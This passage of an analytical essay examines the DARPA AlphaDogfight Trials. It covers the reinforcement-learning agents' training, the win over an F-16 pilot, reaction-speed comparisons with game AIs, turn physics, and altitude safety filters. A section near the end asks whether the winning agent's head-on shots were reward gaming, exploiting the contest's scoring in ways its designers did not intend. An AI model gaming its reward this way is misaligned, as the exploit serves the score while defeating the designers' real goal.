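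Heron used a fairly simple reward, based mainly on the angle and distance to the target. Its first agents learned with soft actor-critic, which Lockheed also used. This algorithm rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied, in addition to the main reward. When the agents stopped improving, in about February or March 2020, Heron switched to proximal policy optimization, which limits how much the policy can change in each update, and restarted the training. Darcey believed the old algorithm had been limiting the agents.

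Heron built a league of 102 opponent agents, which Darcey compared to AlphaStar's league. The agents differed in their rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. The Decoder's *Dogfight AI destroys Air Force pilots in VR test flight* explains that the agent had to fight all the others repeatedly so that it would not specialize in beating one type of opponent.

The results against other AI agents support this explanation. Falco had 213 kills and 16 losses over the three days of the final, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Its opponents had quite varied designs, but they were all developed in the same simulator for at most a year, so they were a narrower test than the thousands of strangers who played against OpenAI Five.

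Falco became known for the head-on gun shot, firing at an opponent as the two aircraft flew toward each other. Heron had not programmed this tactic. Darcey thought the league's agents had become so good at defending themselves in turning fights that many fights ended in draws. The scoring rewarded shots during the opening head-on pass well, so agents that took them won more often, and Heron kept the winners.

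Bell's team had to work more deliberately on flying low. In defensive positions, Heron's earlier agents had hit the hard deck almost half the time, and the team's main goal for the final was to eliminate this.

Falco also changed its controls only about ten times per second, while many of its rivals appeared to use the full fifty. Bell argued in Aviation Today (2020) that the slower rate produced smoother flying. Because the agent could not correct its aim as often, it had to learn to fly a path that would keep its opponent in the cone for the next few seconds.

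### Why Heron beat Lockheed

Heron beat Aurora Flight Sciences 17-2 in the semi-final and Lockheed 16-4 in the final. The fights with Lockheed were closer than the score suggests. Pope and colleagues report that most ended in the first head-on exchange, with Heron's agent, Falco, close to destruction. When Lockheed's agent survived the exchange, it usually gained the better position. The score is therefore weak evidence of which agent was better at a long turning fight.

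The two teams explained the result differently. Bell said the agents pointed at each other, but Lockheed's aim slipped out of the cone for fractions of a second while Falco's stayed on target. Lockheed counted 7 percent more shots for its agent than for Falco, but from further away, where each did less damage. Inside 800 feet, its agent tended to turn away and prepare for the next pass, while Falco kept attacking. Both explanations could be right if Lockheed's higher count includes many brief shots that steadier aim would have merged into fewer, longer ones.

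Pope and colleagues suspect that their own training caused the habit of turning away. Fights had often ended almost as soon as one aircraft got a shot, which left the agent few examples of shooting to learn from, so they multiplied both aircraft's health by ten. A single pass could then rarely finish a fight, and it made sense to give up a close shot for a better position later. In the contest, where health was normal, the fight often ended before a later chance came. The agent also could not observe its opponent's health, so it could not tell when one more second of shooting would win. The flight model was identical in training and the contest, but the difference in health may have been enough to teach the agent a bad habit.

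### The match against a human pilot

DARPA identified the human pilot only by his call sign, Banger. He belonged to the District of Columbia Air National Guard and had flown the F-16 for more than 2,000 hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that he had recently graduated from the Air Force's course for F-16 weapons instructors. He sat in a chair with replica controls and wore a virtual-reality headset.

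The five fights started at different altitudes, with neither side at an advantage. In most of them Falco won quickly with head-on shots as the aircraft met. "Standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working," Banger said between rounds (Pressman, 2020, *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won*). He changed his tactics and lasted longest in the fifth fight, but still lost. The whole match took about ten minutes.

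Lockheed's agent also won all five of its own fights against a graduate of the same course. It took shots from head-on and from the side, and it exploited mistakes that let it get behind the pilot. Its wins show that the 5-0 result did not depend on one company's training method. However, both agents used the same simulator and scoring, and both had the same perfect information.

### What "15-0" and "four billion dogfights" refer to

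The analyst Paul Scharre gives the score as 15-0 in War on the Rocks' *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (2023), but DARPA, APL and reports from the day all give 5-0. The larger number is almost certainly a count of shots. Colin Price, a US Navy commander who led a fighter squadron, wrote in The War Zone that the agent made 15 valid gun attacks over the five fights and the human pilot made none.

Reports of Falco's training make a bigger mistake by confusing training steps with dogfights. Aviation Week describes the training in one place as "at least 4 billion training examples" and in another as "billions of dogfights". If each dogfight lasted a minute, four billion would take about 7,600 years of flying. Darcey told Overt Defense that the four billion were steps, and that he thought each was a tenth of a second long. That fits Bell's figure of about ten control decisions per second.

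Four billion steps of that length add up to 400 million seconds, or about 12.7 years, close to the 12 years of experience some reports gave. Since no fight could last more than five minutes, this would be at least 1.3 million dogfights, and probably several million. The total time is also about 55 times Banger's 2,000 hours in the F-16.

Darcey gave a different total, 31 years, which is almost ten billion steps at ten steps per second. That is consistent with "at least 4 billion", and he may also have included earlier training that the four billion left out. By either figure, Falco needed far more practice than a human pilot, but far less than the 45,000 years of Dota that OpenAI estimated for OpenAI Five.

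### Objections and the organizers' replies

Critics most often objected that the agent had too much information. John Venable, the former F-16 pilot quoted in the first section, told Business Insider that the contest was "gamed to a point where you can't beat it". Darcey agreed that perfect information had given the agent a great advantage, but said the contest was only meant to show that people should take the technology seriously. DeMay and colleagues also list perfect information among the "unrealistic characteristics" of the agents' victories.

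APL had tried to narrow the information gap between Banger and the agent. Banger's display showed the distance to the opponent, the closing speed and both aircraft's health. An icon pointed towards the opponent when it was out of view, and the screen flashed red when he was being hit. But he had to read this while searching for the other aircraft through a low-resolution headset, whereas the agent received the same facts as exact numbers. We can't tell how much of the win came from better flying and how much from better information. A second match in which the agent received delayed and slightly wrong data could have helped separate the two.

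Some conditions helped the human. Turning hard presses a pilot into the seat, and at 9 g the body feels nine times its normal weight. Price noted that the last fight included a long turn at 9 g, which Banger did not have to endure. Price had once held 9 g in a centrifuge for about 30 seconds, after which he went home and took a nap. Banger could also learn from one fight to the next, while the rules did not let the agents learn during the event.

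Other objections concerned safety. In practice fights, training rules require pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart and forbid head-on gun shots, but Falco sometimes passed within 100 feet of its opponents. The rules exist mainly to prevent collisions, but the Center for Public Integrity points out that an attacker who destroys an enemy at very close range may also fly into the debris. Pope and colleagues mention no penalty for this in their description of the scoring.

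Javorsek acknowledged that both aircraft had "routinely" broken the limits. These were training rules that would not apply in a war, so the agent's behaviour could still have been realistic. Banger thought that years of obeying the rules had shaped his habits, and that he might be uncomfortable flying where he could collide with something. If so, part of the agent's advantage came from how air forces train their pilots, and different training might reduce it.

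Guy Snodgrass, the former TOPGUN instructor, objected that the pilot was "playing the AI's game". He argued that AI does very well at a narrow job in an unchanging environment but badly when conditions vary. DARPA's Tim Grayson, who directed the office responsible for the trials, largely agreed. He called dogfighting "a closed-world problem that an AI algorithm can learn really well" and thought machines were still a long way from managing a battle. Justin Mock, a weapons-school graduate who commentated on the final for DARPA, did not think the trials settled what AI pilots could do in general. He said in Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* that "in this specific scenario, we've got AI that works".

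Five fights are also a small sample. If the two sides had been equally good, one would still have won all five about once in every 16 matches. Lockheed's 5-0 score and the fact that Banger never got a shot make luck a poor explanation. But the five fights can't show how other pilots would do after weeks of practice against the agents. DARPA planned to take the simulator to Nellis Air Force Base so that more pilots could try.

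Snodgrass had predicted that the same algorithm would crash in a real dogfight, and Heron expected crashes too. Darcey said Heron would next fly small drones with a wingspan of two or three feet, "commercially available and cheap because we are going to crash them". The drones would at first receive their opponent's position from an outside source, as Falco had, so that Heron could test whether the agent could control a real aircraft before it also had to find an enemy. Janes (2021) reported that Shield AI bought Heron in July 2021 and said that together they would bring AI pilots to military aircraft sooner.

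DARPA's claims grew stronger after the contest. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), published six days after the match, Javorsek said that the agent had beaten a human "in this limited environment". By March 2021, in his defence conference slides *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, Javorsek (2021) listed as "not debatable" the claim that human pilots without AI assistance will lose to an opponent who has it. The trials can't support so strong a claim, because no AI-assisted pilot took part and the agents that beat the human pilots had information that no aircraft's sensors could have given them. The trials do support a more modest point in his slides, that the teams mostly applied existing methods and within months had an agent that could beat an expert pilot at a simulated gun duel.

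## What are faster reactions worth when physics limits the aircraft?

A computer can react faster than a pilot and never gets tired, but its faster reactions may help it less in a fighter jet than in a game. Game agents certainly gained from this kind of advantage, and StarCraft players spent much of 2019 arguing about whether it explained AlphaStar's victories. But a StarCraft unit can change direction almost as soon as it gets a command, while a fighter jet needs several seconds to turn around, no matter how early the command comes.

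### How fast was AlphaStar?

StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute (APM). In January 2019, DeepMind announced AlphaStar's 10-0 record against two professionals and reported that the agent averaged 277 APM, compared with 390 for Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and 678 for Dario "TLO" Wünsch. The agent took an average of 350 milliseconds to respond to what it observed. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won by making better decisions, rather than through "superior click-rate, faster reaction times, or the raw interface".

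These averages were misleading. Five days later, DeepMind added a note that rapid-fire keys had raised Wünsch's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. Professionals give many commands that achieve nothing. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found that Komincz's busiest five seconds in one game reached 615 APM, against 495 for AlphaStar. But Komincz reached his peak early in the game by switching repeatedly between his workers and his main building, perhaps to warm up his fingers, while AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably won it the game.

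Korzekwa therefore compared speeds during combat. In 15 games between professionals, players mostly peaked at 200 to 350 APM, and he found no clear case above 450. In every game AlphaStar won against Komincz, it had a five-second peak of almost 500 APM or more, without any wasted clicks. Korzekwa judged by eye which moments counted as combat, and he isn't an expert player, but the gap is wide enough that his main conclusion, that speed substantially helped AlphaStar win, is probably right.

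Some critics gave much higher figures. *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, an online discussion of one critique, cites bursts of more than 1,000 APM lasting five seconds. Part of the difference may come from counting methods, because StarCraft's counter can record one of AlphaStar's commands as three actions. A participant in the discussion argued that AlphaStar clicked about as often as its opponent for most of the match, but "its clicks are just better". AlphaStar specified units directly, while a person has to move a mouse to the right unit in a crowd and sometimes misses.

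AlphaStar could also see all the visible units on the map at once, while a person sees one screenful and must move the camera. DeepMind trained a new version that had to move a camera too, and Komincz beat it. But that version had trained for only seven days, and Korzekwa notes that agents with that much training lost 94 percent of their games against the ones that had beaten Komincz. Vinyals and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using agents that had only imitated human games. The agent that saw the whole map beat a built-in opponent 96 percent of the time, and the one with a camera 87 percent.

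For the public games later in 2019, DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 commands in any five seconds, including camera movements. The agent took about 110 milliseconds to process what it saw and act. It decided in advance when to look next. The delay averaged 370 milliseconds but was sometimes several seconds, so the agent could be late to notice something unexpected. Wünsch, who helped DeepMind set the limits, called its control "excellent and precise" but said it "doesn't feel superhuman".

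This slower AlphaStar still ranked above 99.8 percent of players, so most of its skill didn't depend on superhuman speed. But Korzekwa, who studied its games before DeepMind published the results, doubted it would have been the favourite in a rematch with Wünsch. The extra speed may have turned a very good player into one that could beat professionals 10-0.

In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues loosened the limit on how fast the agent could act during training, and it became weaker. They suggest that it learned to perfect small fights instead of learning a variety of strategies.

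### When a quick reaction wins a game

OpenAI Five, the Dota agent, reacted in 167 to 267 milliseconds, according to Berner and colleagues, who put human reaction time at about 250. Part of that delay arose because the agent received data from only every fourth frame, so up to a tenth of a second could pass before it received data on a new event. Even so, *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reports the AI researcher Mike Cook's observation that the agent interrupted spells and combined attacks in ways that looked impossible for people. A person can react in a quarter of a second to a signal they are waiting for, but in a fight between ten heroes they first have to notice which of many possible events has happened, while the agent receives all the information at once.

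An agent may also react faster than the game requires. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) describes agents that played capture the flag, in which players tag opponents while trying to steal their flag. The agents tried to tag an opponent 258 milliseconds after first seeing it, compared with 559 for humans. But agents that took up to 375 milliseconds on average to make a successful tag won just as often. At 448 milliseconds, their win rate fell to 85 percent.

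Two fighting games help explain when reaction speed matters. In the game studied in *FootsiesGym* (2026), agents that could act without delay stopped anticipating each other and reacted to every move. With longer delays, they had to predict the opponent's moves. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an agent that reacted in 33 milliseconds. But its character's attacks took about 250 milliseconds to take effect, so the agent gained less from its fast reactions than it would have with a quicker character.

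Prediction can also make up for slow reactions. The agents in *At Human Speed* (2018) played the same game much worse when their actions took effect after a delay. The researchers then added a network that predicted what the game would look like by the time each action took effect. With this network, the agents could challenge world-class players at human reaction speed.

### Why unlimited speed is so powerful in StarCraft

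StarCraft rewards speed unusually well because a player can command hundreds of units, each of which obeys almost immediately. *Automaton 2000 micro bot* describes a script that two players wrote in the game's map editor. It sent 100 zerglings, small creatures that fight with their claws, against 20 siege tanks. A tank's shell damages everything near where it lands, so a tightly packed group normally takes heavy losses. The script predicted which zergling each tank would fire at and moved the others away before the shell landed. The zerglings destroyed all 20 tanks, and 19 zerglings survived.

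This took about 8,000 actions per minute, many times more than any person can manage. The script, which used no reinforcement learning, had an easy opponent because the tanks chose their targets by a simple rule it could predict. But Paul Scharre makes a broader claim in War on the Rocks, that agents without speed limits are "effectively invincible in small-unit tactics".

A StarCraft bot can win small fights and still lose the game. Vinyals and colleagues report that the best bots before AlphaStar could carry out tens of thousands of actions per minute but had never beaten a professional or even a strong amateur. Although no human could have matched the bots' control of individual units, players could presumably beat them through better planning.

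### How quickly a jet can turn

An aircraft turns by banking, so that some of its lift pulls it sideways. Let n be its lift divided by its weight, so that a pilot "pulling 7 g" is flying at n = 7. In a level turn, one part of the lift must hold the aircraft up, which by Pythagoras's theorem leaves √(n² − 1) times its weight to pull it sideways. If V is its speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s², then:

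turn rate = g√(n² − 1) / V

turn radius = V² / (g√(n² − 1))

The first formula gives radians per second, and multiplying by 57.3 converts these to degrees.

A jet flying at 200 metres per second (about 390 knots) and pulling 7 g in a level turn accelerates sideways at 9.81 × √(7² − 1), or about 68 m/s². Dividing this by the speed gives a turn rate of 0.34 radians, or 19.5 degrees, per second. The turn radius is 200² / 68, or about 590 metres, and the jet needs a little over 9 seconds to reverse its direction.

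If an agent and a human fly identical jets and the agent starts its turn a quarter of a second sooner, it gains about 4.9 degrees of heading at a turn rate of 19.5 degrees per second. If both then turn equally hard, that lead doesn't grow. After a head-on pass, a pilot needs to gain roughly 180 degrees to end up behind the opponent, so the agent would need about 37 such gains.

### What each advantage is worth in a turning fight

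The advantage of quick reactions may be smaller than those 5 degrees, because a human pilot can anticipate an opponent's turns. A jet must roll before it can turn in a new direction, and its opponent can see it rolling. Even at the full sideways acceleration of 68 m/s², it would move only about 2 metres from its previous path in a quarter of a second (½ × 68 × 0.25²), and 34 metres in a full second. A good pilot can therefore make up for much of a quarter-second delay by anticipating, unless they were looking the wrong way.

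Quick reactions matter more when an opportunity lasts only a second or two, as in a head-on gun shot. They may also help in rapid reversals, where each change of direction offers another chance to gain a few degrees. But Falco, Heron's winning agent, used only about a fifth of the control changes that the contest allowed, so winning did not require making decisions as often as possible.

Fine control can be worth more than a quick start because the gain grows for as long as the turn lasts. If a pilot averages 6.5 g when the aircraft could hold 7, the turn rate drops from 19.5 to about 18 degrees per second. An agent that holds 7 g gains 1.4 degrees on that pilot every second, and after three and a half seconds it has gained more than it would by reacting a quarter of a second sooner. The flight computer in an F-16 reduces this advantage by keeping the jet within its limits even if the pilot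 pulls the stick all the way back. Human pilots still have to judge when to trade speed for a tighter turn, and an agent that judges this better could gain much more than it would from the extra half g.

Better attention probably helps less in a duel than it did in StarCraft, since there is only one opponent to watch. A pilot still has to look over a shoulder for that opponent while tracking speed and height, and a single lapse near the ground can be fatal. The advantage would grow with several aircraft in the fight, if the agent's sensors detected them all.

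The human body sets the clearest limit. The heart has to pump blood up about 30 centimetres to reach the brain, which takes roughly 23 millimetres of mercury of pressure for each g. At 5 g it takes about 117 millimetres, nearly all the pressure a healthy heart produces at rest. Pilots first lose part of their vision and can then pass out. A trained pilot who wears an inflatable suit and strains their muscles hard can endure about 9 g for short periods. A pilot who passes out may be unable to fly for 20 to 30 seconds, during which an aircraft moving at 200 metres per second travels 4 to 6 kilometres.

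Fatigue could therefore decide a long fight. If it limits a pilot to 5 g, the aircraft turns at about 14 degrees per second, and an agent that continued at 7 g would gain 180 degrees in just over half a minute. But the aircraft may be unable to sustain the turn for long enough to tire the pilot. A jet that loses speed as quickly as the Navy's T-45 trainer must soon ease its turn, whoever is flying it. Endurance helps most in powerful fighters at low altitude, where the engines can sustain a hard turn for longer than the pilot can.

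### What an uncrewed aircraft could add

An F-16 flown by an agent still has an F-16's wings, and its normal limit of 9 g is close to what a trained pilot can stand. To turn much harder, an air force would need an aircraft designed for it. At a constant 200 metres per second, the equations give these results:

| Load | Turn rate (degrees per second) | Radius (metres) | Time to reverse direction (seconds) |
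|---|---|---|---|
| 5 g | 13.8 | 832 | 13.1 |
| 7 g | 19.5 | 590 | 9.2 |
| 9 g | 25.1 | 456 | 7.2 |
| 12 g | 33.6 | 341 | 5.4 |

An aircraft pulling 12 g instead of 9 g would turn more than 8 degrees further every second. That is far more than an agent gains by reacting faster, but the wings might not be able to produce a 12 g turn.

At a given height, the maximum lift a wing can produce grows with the square of the speed. If a jet's wing can manage at most 7 g at 200 metres per second, the jet must fly at 262 metres per second to pull 12 g. It then turns at 25.7 degrees per second, rather than the 33.6 it would reach if it could pull 12 g at 200 metres per second. The radius of the turn is about 585 metres, almost the same as in the 7 g turn. A tighter turn would require a larger wing, which adds weight and drag.

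The structure also has to carry the load. At 12 g, each tonne of aircraft, fuel and weapons presses on its supports as if it weighed 12 tonnes. Removing the cockpit and ejection seat saves weight, but strengthening everything else adds some back. Engineers already build missiles to withstand loads that would kill a pilot, though a high load alone does not produce a quick turn. A missile pulling 30 g at 800 metres per second turns at only 21 degrees per second, in a circle with a radius of about 2.2 kilometres.

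Drag then limits how long a hard turn can last. Suppose that the jet's wing produces five times as much lift as drag in its hardest turns, and that its engine's thrust equals the jet's weight. At 7 g, the drag is 1.4 times the weight, so the jet slows by about 4 metres per second every second, which is close to the T-45's 8 knots. At 12 g, the drag is 2.4 times the weight, and the jet slows by almost 14 metres per second every second. Within about three seconds, it will have slowed to 230 metres per second, where its wing can pull only a little over 9 g. For the rest of the turn, having no pilot aboard hardly helps unless the fight lasts long enough to exhaust a human. A more powerful engine or a dive would extend the advantage, but the engine would add weight and the dive would eventually use up the jet's height.

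### Do the advantages carry over even if the algorithms do not?

Scharre accepts that the algorithms and tactics used in chess, StarCraft or Dota would not work in real combat, but he expects AI's "speed, awareness, precision, coordination, calculated risk-taking, and aggression" to be extremely valuable there. He points out that game designers may slow an agent down to make a match fair, but an army has no reason to. Canaan and colleagues make a similar point about real-world tasks in general.

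Scharre is right that fairness doesn't matter in war, and an agent's steady control and resistance to fatigue should help in any aircraft. But his strongest evidence for speed comes from games in which an agent controls many units that respond immediately. In a duel, the agent controls one aircraft, and the turn equations limit how fast it can turn however quickly the agent reacts. He describes dogfighting as a contest "where split-second timing matters", but an aircraft in a turning fight turns about 5 degrees in a split second.

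Coordination could matter more. Several aircraft attacking at exactly the right moment might achieve something no single aircraft could, but a one-on-one duel can't test that possibility.

Risk-taking is harder to transfer to real combat than Scharre suggests. OpenAI Five was good at judging when a badly wounded hero should attack, but it learned this in a game where heroes come back to life. An air force might accept similar risks with a cheap drone but not with an expensive fighter. Its engineers would have to include a penalty for losing aircraft in the agent's reward, or the agent would learn to sacrifice them whenever this improved its chance of winning.

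Faster reactions also can't help until the pilot or AI notices the enemy. Surprise decided most of the Vietnam engagements described earlier, and better sensors might have saved many of the crews.

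## How do the rules decide whether precise aim wins?

Falco beat its human opponent mainly with head-on gun shots, which US fighter pilots are not allowed to take in practice fights. Three kinds of rule determined how useful those shots were. The contest's scoring rewarded them, though the organizers could have chosen a different scoring system. Training rules had stopped human pilots from practising them. Air forces write these rules to keep pilots alive in practice, and can drop them in a war. Physical law, which nobody can change, limits how quickly an aircraft can turn and would make head-on shots extremely dangerous in a real aircraft.

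### What pilots may not do in practice

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022) requires aircraft in a practice dogfight to stay at least 500 feet apart, or 1,000 feet at night and in bad weather. An unrestricted fight must stay at least 5,000 feet above the ground. Pilots may practise below that height, but within tighter limits. For example, a dive there may be no steeper than 1 degree for every 100 feet of height, and never steeper than 45 degrees.

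The rule on head-on gun shots is based on the aspect angle, which is 0 degrees when the attacker is directly behind the target and 180 degrees when it is directly in front. Once the two aircraft are within 9,000 feet, a pilot must stop any gun attack at an aspect angle above 135 degrees. Aircraft that meet head-on should each pass to the right, unless that would make their paths cross.

In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, Navy commander Colin Price explains that head-on shots are banned because two pilots who aim their guns at each other are also flying straight at each other. The 5,000-foot limit stands in for the ground. A pilot who drops below it loses the fight but still has 5,000 feet in which to recover.

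The U.S. Air Force also tells pilots to assume that their opponents have not seen them and may move unpredictably. Each pilot must therefore be able to avoid a collision alone, which helps explain why the limit for head-on attacks is as large as 9,000 feet. If both jets fly at 880 feet per second (600 mph), they approach each other at 1,760 feet per second and would collide in 5.1 seconds from 9,000 feet. A jet turning at 7 g accelerates sideways at about 223 feet per second squared, so it needs 2.1 seconds to move 500 feet off its path. If the other pilot does nothing, the turn must begin at least 3,700 feet away, which leaves about three seconds to notice the danger, decide what to do and roll into the turn.

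Price points out that because pilots cannot train for head-on gun shots, most have no habit of taking them, or presumably of defending against them.

### One head-on pass

In the trials, an aircraft could do damage at ranges between 3,000 and 500 feet. The damage rate rose steadily from 0 per second at 3,000 feet to 1 per second at 500 feet. At a closing speed of 1,760 feet per second, two aircraft cover those 2,500 feet in 1.42 seconds. The average damage rate is 0.5 per second, so an agent with perfect aim does 0.5 × 1.42, or about 0.71 units of damage.

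| Distance (feet) | Time before collision (seconds) | Damage per second | Total damage so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 1.14 | 0.4 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 1.0 | 0.71 |

The last half second, when the distance falls from 1,380 to 500 feet, accounts for 58 percent of the total damage. The rate averages about 0.82 units per second over that time, which adds 0.41 units. An agent that starts shooting a quarter of a second late loses only 0.02 units, but one whose aim slips off the target for the final quarter of a second loses 0.23. Under this scoring, steady aim matters far more than a fast reaction. That fits the explanation from Heron's Benjamin Bell that Lockheed's agent lost the final because its aim kept slipping for fractions of a second.

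Aiming also gets harder as the aircraft approach. The agent had to keep its nose within 1 degree of the opponent's centre, which allows an error of 52 feet at a distance of 3,000 feet but less than 9 feet at 500. An opponent turning at 7 g moves 28 feet sideways in half a second, enough to leave this 1-degree cone at 1,000 feet unless the agent follows. DeMay and colleagues report that Banger, the human pilot, survived the early passes of the fifth fight by manoeuvring sharply out of Falco's plane of motion.

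An aircraft can't stay on target this way and also keep a safe distance. If two jets fly past each other on parallel paths 500 feet apart, each is more than 9 degrees off the other's nose at a range of 3,000 feet, and the angle grows as they close. To score, an agent has to fly almost straight at its opponent. The scoring zone ends 0.28 seconds before a collision. Even if both aircraft immediately turned away at a full 7 g, they would move only about 18 feet apart in that time, less than the wingspan of an F-16. An agent could break off at 1,000 feet and still do 64 percent of the damage, but the trials seem not to have penalized collisions, so the agents had little reason to break off early.

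### Could a single pass destroy an aircraft?

Whether a single pass can win depends on how much health each aircraft started with, which Pope and colleagues do not give. The damage formula suggests a value of 1. A perfect pass at 1,760 feet per second would then leave the opponent with 0.29, so the attacker would need a second pass. This matches Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, which describes Falco reducing the "life" of Banger's aircraft over a series of passes.

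A slower approach gives an agent longer to shoot. At a closing speed of 1,250 feet per second, with each aircraft flying at about 425 mph, a perfect pass does exactly 1 unit of damage. A starting health of 1 is therefore also consistent with the "quick kills at the merge" (the moment when the two aircraft meet) that DeMay and colleagues describe.

Pope and colleagues mention that some training fights ended just one simulation step after the first shot. This fits less well, because a step lasted a fiftieth of a second and an aircraft could do at most 0.02 units of damage in that time. Perhaps the loser in those fights had also flown too low. In any case, the share of damage done in the last half second does not depend on the starting health.

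### How different scoring favours a different skill

Other researchers have used the same flight software with very different scoring. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the gun reaches 3.5 kilometres and covers an angle of 8 degrees. An aircraft inside that zone has an 80 percent chance of being destroyed in each simulation step, which lasts a hundredth of a second. Its chance of surviving three steps is less than 1 percent.

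At the closing speed used above, two aircraft would take 6.5 seconds to cross this zone, but one would almost certainly be destroyed within the first few hundredths of a second. An agent that started shooting a quarter of a second late would give its opponent 25 chances to destroy it. Steady aim would hardly matter, because the target needs to be in the zone only briefly and the zone is nearly 500 metres wide at its far end. If both aircraft entered each other's zone in the same step, and the simulator resolved both shots at once, about two thirds of head-on passes would destroy both. An agent penalised for being destroyed would have an incentive to avoid such passes.

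Neither scoring system is much like a real gun. Price says a pilot making a head-on attack has about three seconds to line up the shot while avoiding the other aircraft, and he calls it "a low probability shot". The trials made the shot easier by removing the need to aim ahead of the target, although this matters little when the target is flying straight at the attacker.

Leaving out missiles probably changed the fight even more. Price says a pilot who meets an enemy at close range should try to shoot first, often with a missile. Navy pilots in training often keep fighting after the first shot because missiles can fail, and they sometimes celebrate a gun kill before learning from the recording that a missile would have hit them much earlier. Price is "pretty confident" that an AI could also fire a valid missile shot faster than he could. If so, precision and speed might still help, but an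 agent trained only for gun duels would have learned the wrong timing.

### Why the agents learned the head-on shot

In the trials, damage depended on distance and not on the direction of the attack, so a shot from the front did as much damage as one from behind at the same distance. A frontal shot was available at the start of every fight that began with neither side at an advantage. Agents that took it could win fights that would otherwise have ended in draws.

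Falco could also win without a head-on pass. Brett Darcey of Heron told Overt Defense that when Lockheed's agent or Banger avoided the pass, Falco got behind them with ordinary manoeuvres. He added that the head-on habit could cause trouble in a team, because Falco might fly as if a human wingman would make the same kind of pass, and "a human's not going to do that".

Lockheed's agent was less committed to the head-on shot and tended to turn away inside 800 feet. Pope and colleagues blame the tenfold health that they gave aircraft during training, but their reward formulas may also help explain it. The reward for hitting the opponent fell to half its normal strength at 1,000 feet and to about 2 percent at 800, while the penalty for being hit stayed almost at full strength down to 500. An agent at 700 feet therefore had almost nothing to gain from shooting and a lot to lose by staying in front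 of its opponent's gun. In the contest, however, the last 300 feet of the scoring zone offered about 23 percent of the damage in a head-on pass.

### A discovery or a product of the scoring?

Reward gaming is when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Whether Falco's head-on shots count as an example depends on whether its designers wanted it to win the contest or to fight well in a real aircraft.

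Colonel Javorsek of DARPA told The Next Web (2020) that the agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that the organizers had not considered. Eric Squires, who helped lead the Georgia Tech Research Institute team that finished sixth, described the simulator in GTRI (2020) as a good place to create AI that "can exploit an environment", and warned that a gap remained between the simulator and live flight. But he also took the head-on shots, which are difficult and unusual for human pilots, as evidence of how much an agent can learn on its own.

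Paul Scharre is more enthusiastic in War on the Rocks. He treats the shot as an example of how AI can fight differently from people and cites a fighter pilot who called such shots "almost impossible" for humans.

Both sides are partly right. Holding a target within 1 degree while approaching at that speed takes real skill, and Falco was better at it than any other agent in the contest. But the scoring largely determined whether that skill was worth using in a head-on pass. An air force could drop the training rule in a war, but the danger of collision would remain.

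Pope and colleagues suggest that their agent might make a good wingman where "self-preservation is paramount" and nose-to-nose attacks are not feasible. They have an interest in saying so, since their agent lost to one that specialized in those attacks. But a useful test follows from their argument. The organizers could have counted a collision as a loss for both sides, let the teams retrain, and run the final again. If Heron's new agent had still won with head-on shots, the case for a real discovery would have been much stronger.

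### Teaching a rule with a penalty

Engineers can discourage an agent from breaking a rule by subtracting reward whenever it does. Lockheed's agent lost reward below about 1,300 feet, to keep it above the contest's 1,000-foot limit. The agent in *TempFuser* (2023), which learned to dogfight with a similar gun zone, lost reward below 1,000 feet, to keep it above 250. This penalty encouraged the agent to climb and to slow its descent.

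The penalties seem to have worked well for Lockheed. The version it entered in the final never went below the altitude limit in its 300 test fights. But a version with the same design and one day less training broke the limit three times, and even zero in 300 fights is compatible with a true rate of nearly 1 in 100, which would be far too high for real aircraft. The altitude rule also gave agents a second way to win. Eight of the final version's 191 wins came when the opponent went below the limit.

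An agent will also accept a penalty if the reward is high enough. The policy that chose between Lockheed's three flying policies could gain about 5 points per step for a shot and lose at most 4 for flying low. Between 1,000 and 1,300 feet, it was still about a point ahead whenever it had a shot and the opponent did not. Engineers can raise the penalty, but an agent may then stop attacking near the altitude limit altogether, much as OpenAI's early Dota agents learned never to go near Roshan.

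### Enforcing a rule with a filter

The alternative is a separate program between the agent and the aircraft that checks each command and changes the unsafe ones. Fighters such as the F-16 already have a simple version. When the automatic ground collision avoidance system predicts a crash, it takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

A control barrier function is a mathematical way to build a smoother filter. Engineers first choose a function h that is positive when the aircraft is within its limits and zero at the boundary. For a minimum altitude, this is simply

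h = H − H_min

where H is the altitude and H_min is the floor. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that determines how quickly the aircraft may approach the boundary. With a floor of 5,000 feet and α at 0.1 per second, an aircraft at 6,000 feet has an h of 1,000 and may descend at up to 100 feet per second. At 5,500 feet, it may descend at only 50, and at 5,000 feet it may not descend at all. The closer it gets to the floor, the more slowly it has to approach, so it never goes through.

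However, a real aircraft can't stop descending at once. Two jets flying at 200 metres per second at 6,000 feet, one in a 30-degree dive and the other in a 60-degree dive, both have an h of 1,000. If each pulls up at 5 g, the first needs about 440 feet to level out and stays above the floor, but the second needs almost 1,600 feet and goes through it. A filter based only on altitude would act too late to keep the second jet above the floor.

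*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter called Guardrails that deals with this by repeatedly predicting the path the aircraft would take if it began a backup manoeuvre now. The filter uses the smallest value of h along that path. For the jet in the shallower dive, that value is about 560 feet. For the other jet it is negative, so the filter should have acted earlier.

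Guardrails then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

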